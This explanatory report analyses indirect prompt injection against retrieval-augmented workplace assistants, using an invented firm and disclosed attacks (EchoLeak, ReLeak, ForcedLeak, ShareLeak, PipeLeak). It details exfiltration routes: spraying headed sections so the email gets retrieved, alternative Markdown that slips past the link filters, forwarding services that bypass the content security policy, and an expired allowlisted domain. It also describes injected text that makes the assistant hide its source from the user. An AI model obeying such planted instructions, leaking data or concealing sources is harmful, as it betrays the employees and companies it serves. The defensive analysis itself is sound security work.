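# How retrieval from company data widens the reach of prompt injection

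## Retrieval-augmented assistants and injected messages

A retrieval-augmented assistant is an AI assistant that searches stored records and gives what it finds to a language model to use in its answer. Companies connect such assistants to their mail, customer records and documents so that employees can ask questions in ordinary words and get answers drawn from the company's own files. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from someone entitled to give them. Outsiders can attack a retrieval-augmented assistant this way if they can add text to the records it searches. A stranger's email can then reach the same model that reads contracts and price lists, and the harm it can do depends largely on what else the assistant can retrieve.

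Retrieval began as a remedy for the limits of what a model learns in training, which is hard to update and hard to trace to a source. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave a language model a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They split it into 21 million passages of about 100 words and had the model consult a handful of them for each question. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the collection included strangers' text from the start, but it held no secrets, whereas a company's records contain both strangers' text and secrets.

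### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software copies the records, splits the long ones into passages and stores the passages in a searchable index, from which the assistant retrieves text. Long records are split because the models that prepare text for searching cut off whatever exceeds their maximum length (Baidya, 2026, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*). Some systems match a query against short passages but give the language model the longer section around the match, so the model may read much more than the text that matched.

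Then an employee asks, say, when a customer's service contract runs out.

1. The assistant turns the request into a search query. This may be the employee's own wording or a version that the model has rewritten.
2. The search software compares the query with the index and returns the K passages that score as most similar to it. This is top-K retrieval, and K is usually small. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, set it at 5 in their experiments; Lewis and colleagues trained their system with 5 and 10.
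3. The assistant adds the passages to the context, which is all the text the model reads in one run: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the fetched passages.
4. The model writes an answer or, if the assistant has tools, acts. It might draft an email, change a record or run another search.

A slower, more accurate model often re-scores the shortlist before any of it enters the context. Commercial products otherwise stay close to this outline. Microsoft describes much the same sequence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, PowerPoint and its other office programs. Copilot takes the employee's prompt and looks up related material through Microsoft Graph, which gives access to an organisation's mail, chats and files. It then adds that material to the prompt and sends both to the model. The lookup covers only what the signed-in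 employee may open, because Copilot uses that employee's access rights (delegated permissions).

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A retrieval system needs a way to measure how similar a query is to a passage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the usual method to the vector space model, which Salton and colleagues published in 1975. They turned each document into a long list of weights, one for every term in the vocabulary, and ranked documents by the angle between the document's list and the query's. Current systems still compare angles, but they use embeddings instead of word weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. OpenAI's two newest embedding models return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default, whether the text is a three-word query or several pages long.

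The score that compares two embeddings is their cosine similarity:

sim(u,v) = u·v / (|u||v|)

Here u is the embedding of the query and v is the embedding of a passage. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives u·v. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's numbers, and likewise for |v|. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

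Two-number embeddings are useless in practice but easy to check by hand. If the query is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the software ranks it far lower. Doubling the first passage's numbers to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, because the formula divides out length and only direction affects the score. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 in advance, so the calculation requires only multiplication and addition.

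An exact search would compute this score for every passage in the index, which takes too long when there are millions. Vector databases instead check a well-chosen subset, with a small chance of missing a passage that belonged in the top K. Workplace products also use older keyword matching. In Microsoft's example, an employee looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search includes related words such as "excited" and "amazed", which a search for one exact word would miss.

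Similarity is only a proxy for usefulness, and sometimes a poor one. Baidya points out that a model trained to recognise paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, since the two may share hardly any wording. More importantly for security, cosine similarity takes no account of who wrote a passage or whether it is true. If a product ranks by cosine similarity alone, an email from a stranger can rank as high as a memo from the finance director. A product can add other signals, and Microsoft does rank partly by an employee's close network, but favouring colleagues' documents does not exclude a stranger's email from the results.

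### What the assistant searches

Enterprise search is a single search across many of a company's systems. It holds an index, while the originals stay where they were. Microsoft's index for Copilot covers the user's mailbox, internal web pages, and Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files. Connectors link the assistant to outside systems so that it can also search material in other companies' software. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis service, notes that employees no longer need to recall specific keywords to find something. They also do not need to know which system holds it.

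A customer relationship management (CRM) system holds the names and contact details of the people a company sells to, along with notes of calls, open deals and complaints. It gathers these from the company's website, telephone lines, live chat and marketing, so customers write some of its text. A document store holds files such as contracts, price lists, slide decks and policies. Employees write most of these, but some come from suppliers and customers. The mailbox is the most exposed of the three, because anyone with the address can add to it.

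### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual aims: to override the operator's rules, to talk the model into a different role, or to make it reveal its standing instructions.

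Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The term means instructions written by someone other than the user and hidden in content the assistant reads. The email, form entry, document or invitation that carries them is the injected message. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text where a search will find it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for instance by email. Either way, the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and assistant. According to the threat model in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), being able to place content somewhere the assistant will look is enough.

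In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction rather than as material to judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, describe this fault as one of authority. A candidate has the right to decide what the CV says but not to direct the recruiter's software, and the model does not reliably distinguish between the two.

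Software breaks a model's context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. Standing instructions, retrieved passages and the user's message arrive as a single stream of tokens. Lewis and colleagues' original system joined the question and the retrieved passage end to end, and they had no reason at the time to do otherwise.

David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes that text. A language model has no such separation; inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the fetched text as data and train models to give it less authority, and David C accepts that such measures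 make an attack harder. But the underlying technology still does not distinguish data from instructions, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove the weakness completely. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but it is a reasonable basis for designing a system today.

An injected message can take effect only after the page that carries it enters the assistant's context, and Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) base their defence in *SearchInject* on this fact. Chang and colleagues planted malicious text in 11 standard test collections and found that ordinary questions never retrieved text that was not tailored to the search. Many earlier demonstrations avoided the problem of getting the text retrieved, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when the attacker had sent it. However, Chang and colleagues also found that an attacker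 who tailors the text can get it retrieved almost every time.

Text planted in the index may not take effect until weeks later, and in a shared collection one document can affect every employee whose question retrieves it. The danger extends beyond test collections. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, began with a single email.

### Reach

An injected message that would be a nuisance in a chatbot without retrieval can cause a serious breach in an assistant connected to a company's records. Suppose an employee unknowingly pastes the message into the chatbot and asks for a summary. (This does happen; Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit that added instructions to whatever a visitor copied from a web page.) The message can spoil the summary and try to extract anything else in the conversation, including the operator's standing instructions, but it can't reach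 any other data. If the connected assistant retrieves the same message in a search, both the conversation and whatever the assistant can fetch are exposed.

Reach is the set of records that an injected message can cause the assistant to read, change or disclose. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre makes a similar distinction in its advice to organisations. It warns of exposed data and unauthorised actions when assistants have access to email, files, calendars or business systems. It warns of smaller but still serious harms from customer-facing chatbots, namely manipulated answers and leaked operational details.

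An injected message's reach depends on the assistant's design as well as the size of the index. If the assistant searches once per request and retrieves five passages (K = 5), an injected passage can reach at most four others and the conversation in that run. If the assistant can search again, each round can bring in more records, and the reach grows towards everything the assistant has permission to open. Tools can let the injection change data as well as read it. David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

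Reach measures exposure. A record that the model has read does not leak until it leaves the company through some channel, such as an outgoing email.

### An invented firm

Calder Cold Rooms does not exist. It sells and services walk-in refrigerators for hotels, hospitals and restaurants, and Nadia is one of its twelve salespeople. Her assistant searches three places:

- her mailbox, with some 30,000 messages, many of them from customers and suppliers;
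- the firm's CRM, with 4,000 customer accounts, every one of which any salesperson can open;
- the document store, with 50,000 files, of which Nadia can open 20,000.

Most of those 20,000 files are quotations, contracts and manuals. A few have nothing to do with her work, including those in a folder about the planned purchase of a competitor. A manager once gave all staff access to that folder and then forgot about it. The assistant fetches five passages per search and may search several times for one request. It answers in a chat window, drafts replies to emails and can update entries in the CRM.

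Calder receives an email from an unfamiliar address, asking for the price of a cold room for a small hotel and giving plausible dimensions. Below the enquiry, the email contains several sentences meant for Nadia's assistant, in text that her mail program does not display. The mail system delivers the message and the index takes in a copy, although Nadia is out visiting a customer and has not opened it.

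## From one email to a leak: two disclosed attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

The email in Calder's index has done no harm yet. Before it can leak anything, its hidden instructions have to get past any filter the assistant has, turn up in one of Nadia's searches, direct the model to something worth stealing and get that information out of the company. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, did all of this to Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

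*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim, describes the attack stage by stage. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each stage to the defence that failed. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not run the attack, so their case study checks Aim's reasoning but not its results.

The attacker in this scenario has no account at the victim's company and can only send an email, from any address. The victim is an employee who sometimes asks Copilot about work. The attack is zero-click, meaning it requires nothing from the victim beyond normal use of Copilot. The employee never has to open the email, but does have to ask a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it.

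### Past the injection filter

Microsoft uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into suspect and harmless, to catch injected instructions before they reach the language model that writes Copilot's answers. Aim's email got past the classifier through wording alone. The instructions read like requests to its recipient, and the email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI.

A malicious email can be worded exactly like ordinary business email, which is full of instructions. People ask each other for last quarter's figures and add that the matter should stay between them. Such a message is harmless until a program that can open the figures acts on it, and the classifier has only the wording as input. Ravia also blames a scarcity of good collections of real injections for training, while an injection can take any subject, tone or language. Ravia calls detection of such an email inherently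 difficult, "though not completely unattainable". Aim doesn't report how many injections the filter stops, and that can't be worked out from one email that got through.

### One email under many headings

Aim could not know what an employee would ask. An attacker might study the company and guess, but Ravia expects that to work poorly. A short email takes up one point among the embeddings in the index, and only questions whose embeddings are close to that point will retrieve it. (Ravia assumes here that Copilot searches by embeddings alone, which Aim could not confirm.) The attacker would do better with many points, spread as widely as possible over the subjects people ask about. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker can send many emails or, as Aim did, one long email that the indexing software splits into passages.

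Aim first considered repeating the same instructions with random alterations, such as stray characters or letters replaced by similar-looking symbols. A language model can usually still understand the altered text, but an embedding model may place it far from the original. Aim tried this on text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI embedding model, and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy could be as low as 0.7.

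A score of 0.7 is low for this embedding model. Embedding models differ in how much of the scale they use, and with this one, the unrelated phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher than the altered copy and its original did.

The test supports a fairly narrow claim. Ravia reports the low end of the scores, without an average or the number of texts, and only theorizes that the language model would still understand the altered copies. Besides moving a passage away from its original, an attacker has to get it near a question that somebody will ask. To choose altered copies that cover the space evenly, the attacker also has to know which embedding model the target uses. Aim did not know which one Copilot used, so it dropped the idea.

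The team instead used a simpler method. It divided the email into sections, each headed as a complete guide to a routine staff matter such as onboarding or leave of absence, and put the attack instructions under every heading. When the email was split for retrieval, each section could become a passage with its own embedding, which the heading moved closer to its subject. An employee's question about arranging parental leave would then closely match the section on leave, and could retrieve the attack instructions with it. Retrieving any one section was enough, since each contained the whole attack.

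Questions about leave and onboarding come up in any company, so the sender needed no inside knowledge. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but does not say how often this happened or how many questions the team tried.

The search worked as Microsoft built it at this stage, and no filter failed. Reddy and Gujral class the stage as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. They think Copilot should draw on outside mail only when the user asks for it, and not to answer questions about internal matters. This limit would have kept Aim's email out of the answer to a question about parental leave. It would also make the assistant less useful to someone like Nadia, who asks mostly about what customers have written to her.

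### What the model could read

After Copilot fetched the email, the instructions in it directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Aim Labs calls this a scope violation, in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Copilot's permission checks did not prevent it because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to open.

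Ravia lists what could leak: the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's mail, files and chats, and details Copilot loads in advance, such as the user's and organisation's names. This is serious, but less than some descriptions of EchoLeak suggest. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files, whereas the stages Ravia describes take data that is already in the context. The damage therefore depended on what the employee had been using Copilot for. A single question about parental leave would have exposed little beyond the leave policy, but the same question at the end of a long conversation about an acquisition might have exposed details of the deal. Each later question that retrieved the email gave the attacker another chance.

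### Out through an image

The attacker still needed a way to receive the data. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, so Aim used web addresses. The operator of a web server can see every address requested from it. If the model writes a secret into an address on the attacker's server and something then requests that address, the attacker can read the secret in the server's log, even if the address has no page or picture.

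Aim began with a link in Copilot's answer. Microsoft had anticipated this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites before the employee saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that allows more than one way to write a link. The filter caught the common form but missed another, which Aim used. Data could now leak, but only if the employee clicked the link.

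An image needs no click, because the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. Copilot removed external images as it did links, but the same change of notation bypassed that filter.

The browser did not request the image because the attacker's server was not in the content security policy of Microsoft's page, a list of the places from which the browser may load content. The list had about thirty entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services, and some covered every address under a domain. Aim searched the list for a service that would fetch another address on request. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites and files, had one, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, that required no action from the employee.

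So the browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. A content security policy controls the browser but has no effect on what a server does after the browser contacts it.

Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have made the employee suspicious. To prevent this, the email also included a request that its reader not refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, an employee would have taken the result for a broken link or a broken image.

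The link filter removed ordinary links, and the policy stopped the browser from reaching the attacker's server directly. Each defence worked on the case its designers had in mind but failed on a variant. Aim needed what Ravia calls "tedious digging" to find the variant that got past the browser, so the defences at least made the attack harder.

### Repair and severity

Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported on 11 June, the day Aim published them.

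Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 and 7.5. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The 7.5 score is based on an attack that is easy to carry out over the network and discloses data without altering or destroying any. The attacker needs no account, and the victim doesn't have to do anything.

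Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it told Aim that the attack had affected no customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reports Microsoft's position that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because their employees would have noticed almost nothing and the last request came from Microsoft's servers. The assurance therefore depends mainly on Microsoft's own records. As far as Aim knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have stopped the attack.

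### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the same team published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year after it. Cato Networks, a network security company, had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team, formerly Aim Labs, had become Cato AI Labs.

All three attacks start like EchoLeak. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, nobody opens it, and Copilot fetches it when the employee asks an ordinary question about work. Microsoft had changed its defences since 2025, but the injection filter failed again for a similar reason. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not carry out blunt orders but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. As before, Copilot then read data the employee had permission to see, and the attacks differed from EchoLeak only in how they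 got that data out.

One attack again used an image in Copilot's answer, but this time Bing, Microsoft's search engine, passed the request on. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

Another attack used a feature that EchoLeak did not, Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the company's online storage. The injected message caused Copilot to save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the file in the background. In Cato's tests, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), the data leaked between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the file, so closing the chat at once would not have stopped it.

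The remaining attack used Copilot's code tool, which runs short programs in an environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as cut off from the network. Cato found a way around that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date of each repair. Cato sent its three reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026.

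| Attack | How the data left | Reported | Fixed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Image in the answer, passed on by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 and 7.5 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Image in the answer, passed on by Bing | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Not yet public |
| ReLeak, generated files (CVE-2026-124132) | Link in a saved file, requested by background processing | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Not yet public |
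| ReLeak, code tool (CVE-2026-78501) | Direct request from the code tool | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

Microsoft fixed the code tool within four to seven weeks of the report, while the other two repairs took about 12 to 16 weeks. Antipov notes that the code tool flaw's CVSS score was originally 7.4 before a revision raised it to 8.6. Microsoft assigns its severity labels separately from CVSS and labels this flaw Critical, although 8.6 is "high" on the CVSS scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0.

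Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers and said in its advisory that customers don't need to do anything. When Cato published its findings, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Antipov notes that assistants companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

Nearly everything public about ReLeak comes from Cato, which sells products for securing AI applications and agents. Ravia's post on EchoLeak also ends by recommending the company's own guardrails. The team therefore has a commercial interest in the view that existing protections are inadequate, and in its verdict, which Faisal quotes, that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger, because Microsoft repaired all four and would have had little reason to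 do so if the attacks had not worked. It is much less certain how easily an ordinary criminal could have found and used them.

### Why closing exits one at a time is hard

EchoLeak and ReLeak got into Copilot the same way, and Copilot came to read internal data the same way in both. Microsoft had closed the exit that let data leave through Teams, but Cato found three others. Two of them used new Copilot features, file generation and the code tool. The third, the image attack, is in some ways the most discouraging because it didn't depend on a new feature. It reused the 2025 exit, with a different Microsoft service passing on the request.

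In June 2026 the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, which combined three bugs in Copilot to steal data with one click, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*. Antipov says that SearchLeak also sent its data out through Bing, by a similar route. Within about two months, Cato reported an attack that sent data out through Bing without a click. One of the SearchLeak researchers had earlier disclosed Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Next Web, Microsoft received that report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026.

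An exit channel is any route by which fetched data can leave the organisation. It requires only that some part of the product sends a request to an outside server and that the model has some influence over what the request contains. A few hundred characters in a web address are enough to hold a password or the price in a contract. Microsoft's features for loading pictures and processing stored documents routinely send requests, so they can create an exit channel without anyone intending it.

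The fault in Teams and Bing is known as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request on the attacker's behalf. Web developers have guarded against it for years. The Next Web argues that prompt injection makes such old flaws dangerous again, and EchoLeak supports this. A Teams service that fetches outside content is mostly harmless when the address comes from someone who doesn't know the company's secrets, but it can leak those secrets when the address comes from a model that has just read them.

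The controls are also spread across different parts of the system. The link filter edits the text of Copilot's answers, and the content security policy restricts the browser that displays them. Neither applies to a PDF that a background process opens several minutes later, and the code tool has its own network rules. Fixing one of these places doesn't protect the others, and whoever adds the next feature has to consider the problem again. Some of the routes that can leak data are also useful to users, who would lose link previews if Microsoft stopped Teams from fetching outside content altogether.

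Finding ways to get data out of Copilot may also be getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents for part of their search. Under the team's direction, the agents wrote test cases, studied how Copilot refused them and adjusted the next attempt. Defenders can run the same kind of search before a release, but an attacker needs only one working method that they missed.

A designer can instead forbid outgoing requests by default and permit only a few. Reddy and Gujral suggest, among other things, a much stricter content security policy and a signed media proxy. With a signed proxy, images load only through the company's own server, and only from addresses the product has cryptographically signed. An address the model made up has no signature, so the proxy does not request it. In their table of defences, both measures stop the zero-click leak.

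The table's ratings are predictions. The accompanying text refers to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments. The ratings are also not entirely consistent with the text, which says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders for questions about internal projects. The table marks a default of internal sources only as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The case for the stricter policy also depends on which domains it allows. Reddy and Gujral would permit only the product's own domains, but the Teams service used to bypass the 2025 policy belonged to Microsoft. The list would have to exclude every service that forwards requests, including Microsoft's own.

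The signed proxy is in principle the stronger defense, because it checks the individual address and not just the domain. It would probably have stopped both image attacks, but it would not have stopped requests from the generated files or the code tool, which never passed through the chat page. Blocking those requests requires the same rule on the servers that process files and run code.

Calder's assistant can do less than Copilot, so the ways data could leave through it are easier to list. If its chat window loads images from outside, data can leave as soon as an answer appears. Stolen data that it writes into the CRM stays inside the firm unless another program copies it into, for example, a quotation or a customer newsletter. Data can also leave in the replies it drafts. The reply to the stranger who wrote about a cold room for a small hotel could include another customer's prices, and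 Nadia might send it without reading the whole draft.

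## How an outsider's text gets stored and then retrieved

The stranger who wrote to Calder needed only an email address. Companies also let outsiders add text to their records in other places, usually for good business reasons:

- Some companies give an AI agent its own mailbox, and the agent reads each new message without waiting for an employee's question.
- Web enquiry forms copy whatever a visitor types into the CRM, often from a free-text box with room for several pages.
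- Support tickets contain customers' complaints in their own words, plus anything they paste in or attach.
- Suppliers, customers and job applicants share documents, and anyone with editing rights can change a shared file after an employee has checked it.
- Calendar invitations have a description field, and many calendar programs show an invitation before the recipient has accepted it.

Researchers have injected messages through all of these routes. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes demonstrations in which the security company Zenity used manipulated tickets in the work-tracking program Jira and documents containing invisible text. GeminiJack, an attack on Google's workplace assistant, could start from a calendar invitation.

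Criminals have begun to do the same with email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a phishing campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message had a password-protected attachment and hidden text for the employee's AI assistant. If the employee overlooked the email, the hidden text could make the assistant's inbox summary present it as urgent. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, and its public-sector domain helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. The campaign was meant to get the employee to open the attachment, not to search the company's records. Barracuda did not say how widespread it was.

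Barracuda recommends removing invisible characters and hidden elements before an AI system reads an email. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but an outsider doesn't always need to hide an instruction. Few people read a long web form entry in full, and a visible instruction can look like a customer's request.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells one of the most widely used CRM systems, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that read and act on the records in it. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma told Salesforce about an attack on Agentforce. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak, gave it a CVSS score of 9.4 and published the details on 25 September. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of Noma's full report on a security forum.

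The attack began with a form on a company's public website. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission into a lead, the CRM record of a possible customer. Noma found that the form's name, company and email fields accept only 40 to 80 characters. The Description field accepts 42,000, roughly 7,000 English words, so Noma put its instructions there.

Noma wrote the instructions as a customer's questions. One asked how many leads the company had, and another asked for the leads' email addresses. The last item asked for an image at the end of the reply, with those email addresses written into the image's web address. Noma also included a question about mixing colours. It had asked the agent this question earlier to test whether Agentforce would answer something unrelated to Salesforce data, and the agent had answered it.

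The text then sat in the CRM until an employee asked about the lead. In Noma's test, the employee told the agent to look up the lead by name, respond to the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent searched the CRM for the other leads' email addresses, which the employee was allowed to see, and added the image to its answer.

The employee's request made the attack easier. It named the planted record, so the record did not have to rank above others to enter the context. It also told the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked, so an agent that did so was obeying the employee as much as the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) calls the request a standard query, and a busy salesperson might well type something like it. A request to summarize the week's new leads would have been a harder test, but Noma does not report trying one.

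As in EchoLeak, a content security policy let the browser load images only from a list of permitted domains. Aim had to find a trusted service that would forward its request, whereas Noma found that one domain on Salesforce's list had expired and bought it for $5. The policy still permitted that domain, so the browser could send the data to Noma's server.

Salesforce took back control of the domain. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that on 8 September the company also began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce, which stopped agents from sending output to any other address. In the alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described this control as protection "after a successful prompt injection". The repair therefore blocked a route for sending data out, but an outsider could still get 42,000 characters of text to the agent.

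Salesforce also made two changes to Agentforce in August 2025 that require agents to ask a person to confirm before taking certain actions, such as updating a customer's contact details or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason for both changes, but neither entry mentions ForcedLeak.

Noma warned that an attacker could have obtained sales forecasts, internal communications and months of customer history. Its demonstration targeted a count of leads and their email addresses. The wider claim is plausible because the agent could look up more than that, but Noma estimated what the agent could have reached rather than measuring it.

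### Public forms feeding agents

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule, published two attacks that also started with a form. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and PipeLeak affected Agentforce.

Text from outside had already caused problems for Copilot Studio. In July 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* described a test in which Zenity replicated an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with the tool. Zenity emailed the replica an injection, and the agent emailed customer data back. Microsoft issued a fix within two months. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that recognised Zenity's specific text.

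The ShareLeak attack used a comment field in a SharePoint form. An agent built in Copilot Studio processed each submission, and Capsule found that the software added the comment to the agent's standing instructions without checking it. When Capsule submitted a comment that imitated those instructions, the agent looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to an outside address, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

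Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. The software meant to detect confidential data leaving the company did not react, because the agent had used Outlook in an authorised way. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) dates Capsule's discovery of the flaw to 24 November 2025 and Microsoft's repair to 15 January 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a CVSS score of 7.5.

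PipeLeak began the same way as ForcedLeak. An outsider filled in a public lead form, an employee later asked the agent to review the lead, and the agent looked up other leads. The agent then emailed those leads out with its own email tool, so Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses did not apply. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the team did not hit a limit on how many records the agent would send. He was describing one test setup, and neither article gives a count of the records.

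Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", since customers can require a person to approve each message. Paz objected that an agent whose every action needs approval is hardly an agent. I think Salesforce has the stronger argument, because customers could require approval only for outgoing email, the route by which their records could reach strangers, and leave searches and summaries automatic. It is less clear whether Salesforce has since fixed the flaw. VentureBeat reported Capsule's view that the email route remained open, while CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) stated that both companies had fixed their flaws. Capsule sells a product that checks agents' actions before they run, and it announced its first funding on the day it published the attacks.

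### The condition for being fetched

In all three form attacks, the outsider's text reached the model without relying on a similarity search. Either the employee pointed the agent to the lead, or the form submission itself triggered the agent. An email in a mailbox of 30,000 messages reaches the model only if the search returns it.

For top-K retrieval by cosine similarity, the condition is short. Let q be the search query, m the injected message (or the passage of it that the index holds) and s_K the score of the K-th best genuine passage. The search fetches m when

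sim(q, m) > s_K

Suppose Nadia asks which cold rooms would suit a small hotel, and the five best genuine passages score 0.84, 0.82, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78. With K = 5, the stranger's email must score above 0.78 to be retrieved. If it scores 0.80, it ranks fourth and replaces the lowest-scoring genuine passage in the context. If she asks about something the firm has few records on, the fifth-best passage might score only 0.60, and the email would only have to beat that.

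The other 29,995 messages in the mailbox don't affect the result. Adding more records to the index won't keep an injected message from being retrieved unless some of them match the same question more closely.

### Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests

Chang and colleagues measured how hard this condition is to meet. Their 11 test collections ranged from about 26,000 scientific documents to 8.8 million web passages. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions, added one malicious text per question and checked whether that text ranked in the top five results.

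Without tailoring, the malicious text in this test was never retrieved. It was a bare instruction to answer "Yes" to everything and had no subject in common with the questions. The test shows that such an instruction can't be counted on to turn up by chance, but not that text needs mathematical tuning to be retrieved. EchoLeak's email, which covered many topics, got into Copilot's context with suitable headings.

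The researchers then put a short prefix in front of the same text. A program chose the prefix by trying many combinations of words and favouring those that brought the whole text's embedding closer to the question's. In seven of the collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens got the text into the top five almost every time. Two others, MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (arguments), needed about 15 tokens for the rate to pass 80%, as it typically did, and sometimes 90%. Copying the question in front of the text worked less well on these collections, and on ArguAna it succeeded only about 20% of the time.

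Collection size had no visible effect on the results, but competition from genuine passages did. Chang and colleagues recorded the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, s_K in the condition above. It averaged about 0.64 on a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. Questions are therefore best protected when many genuine records answer them well, which leaves a company's rare or awkward questions the most exposed.

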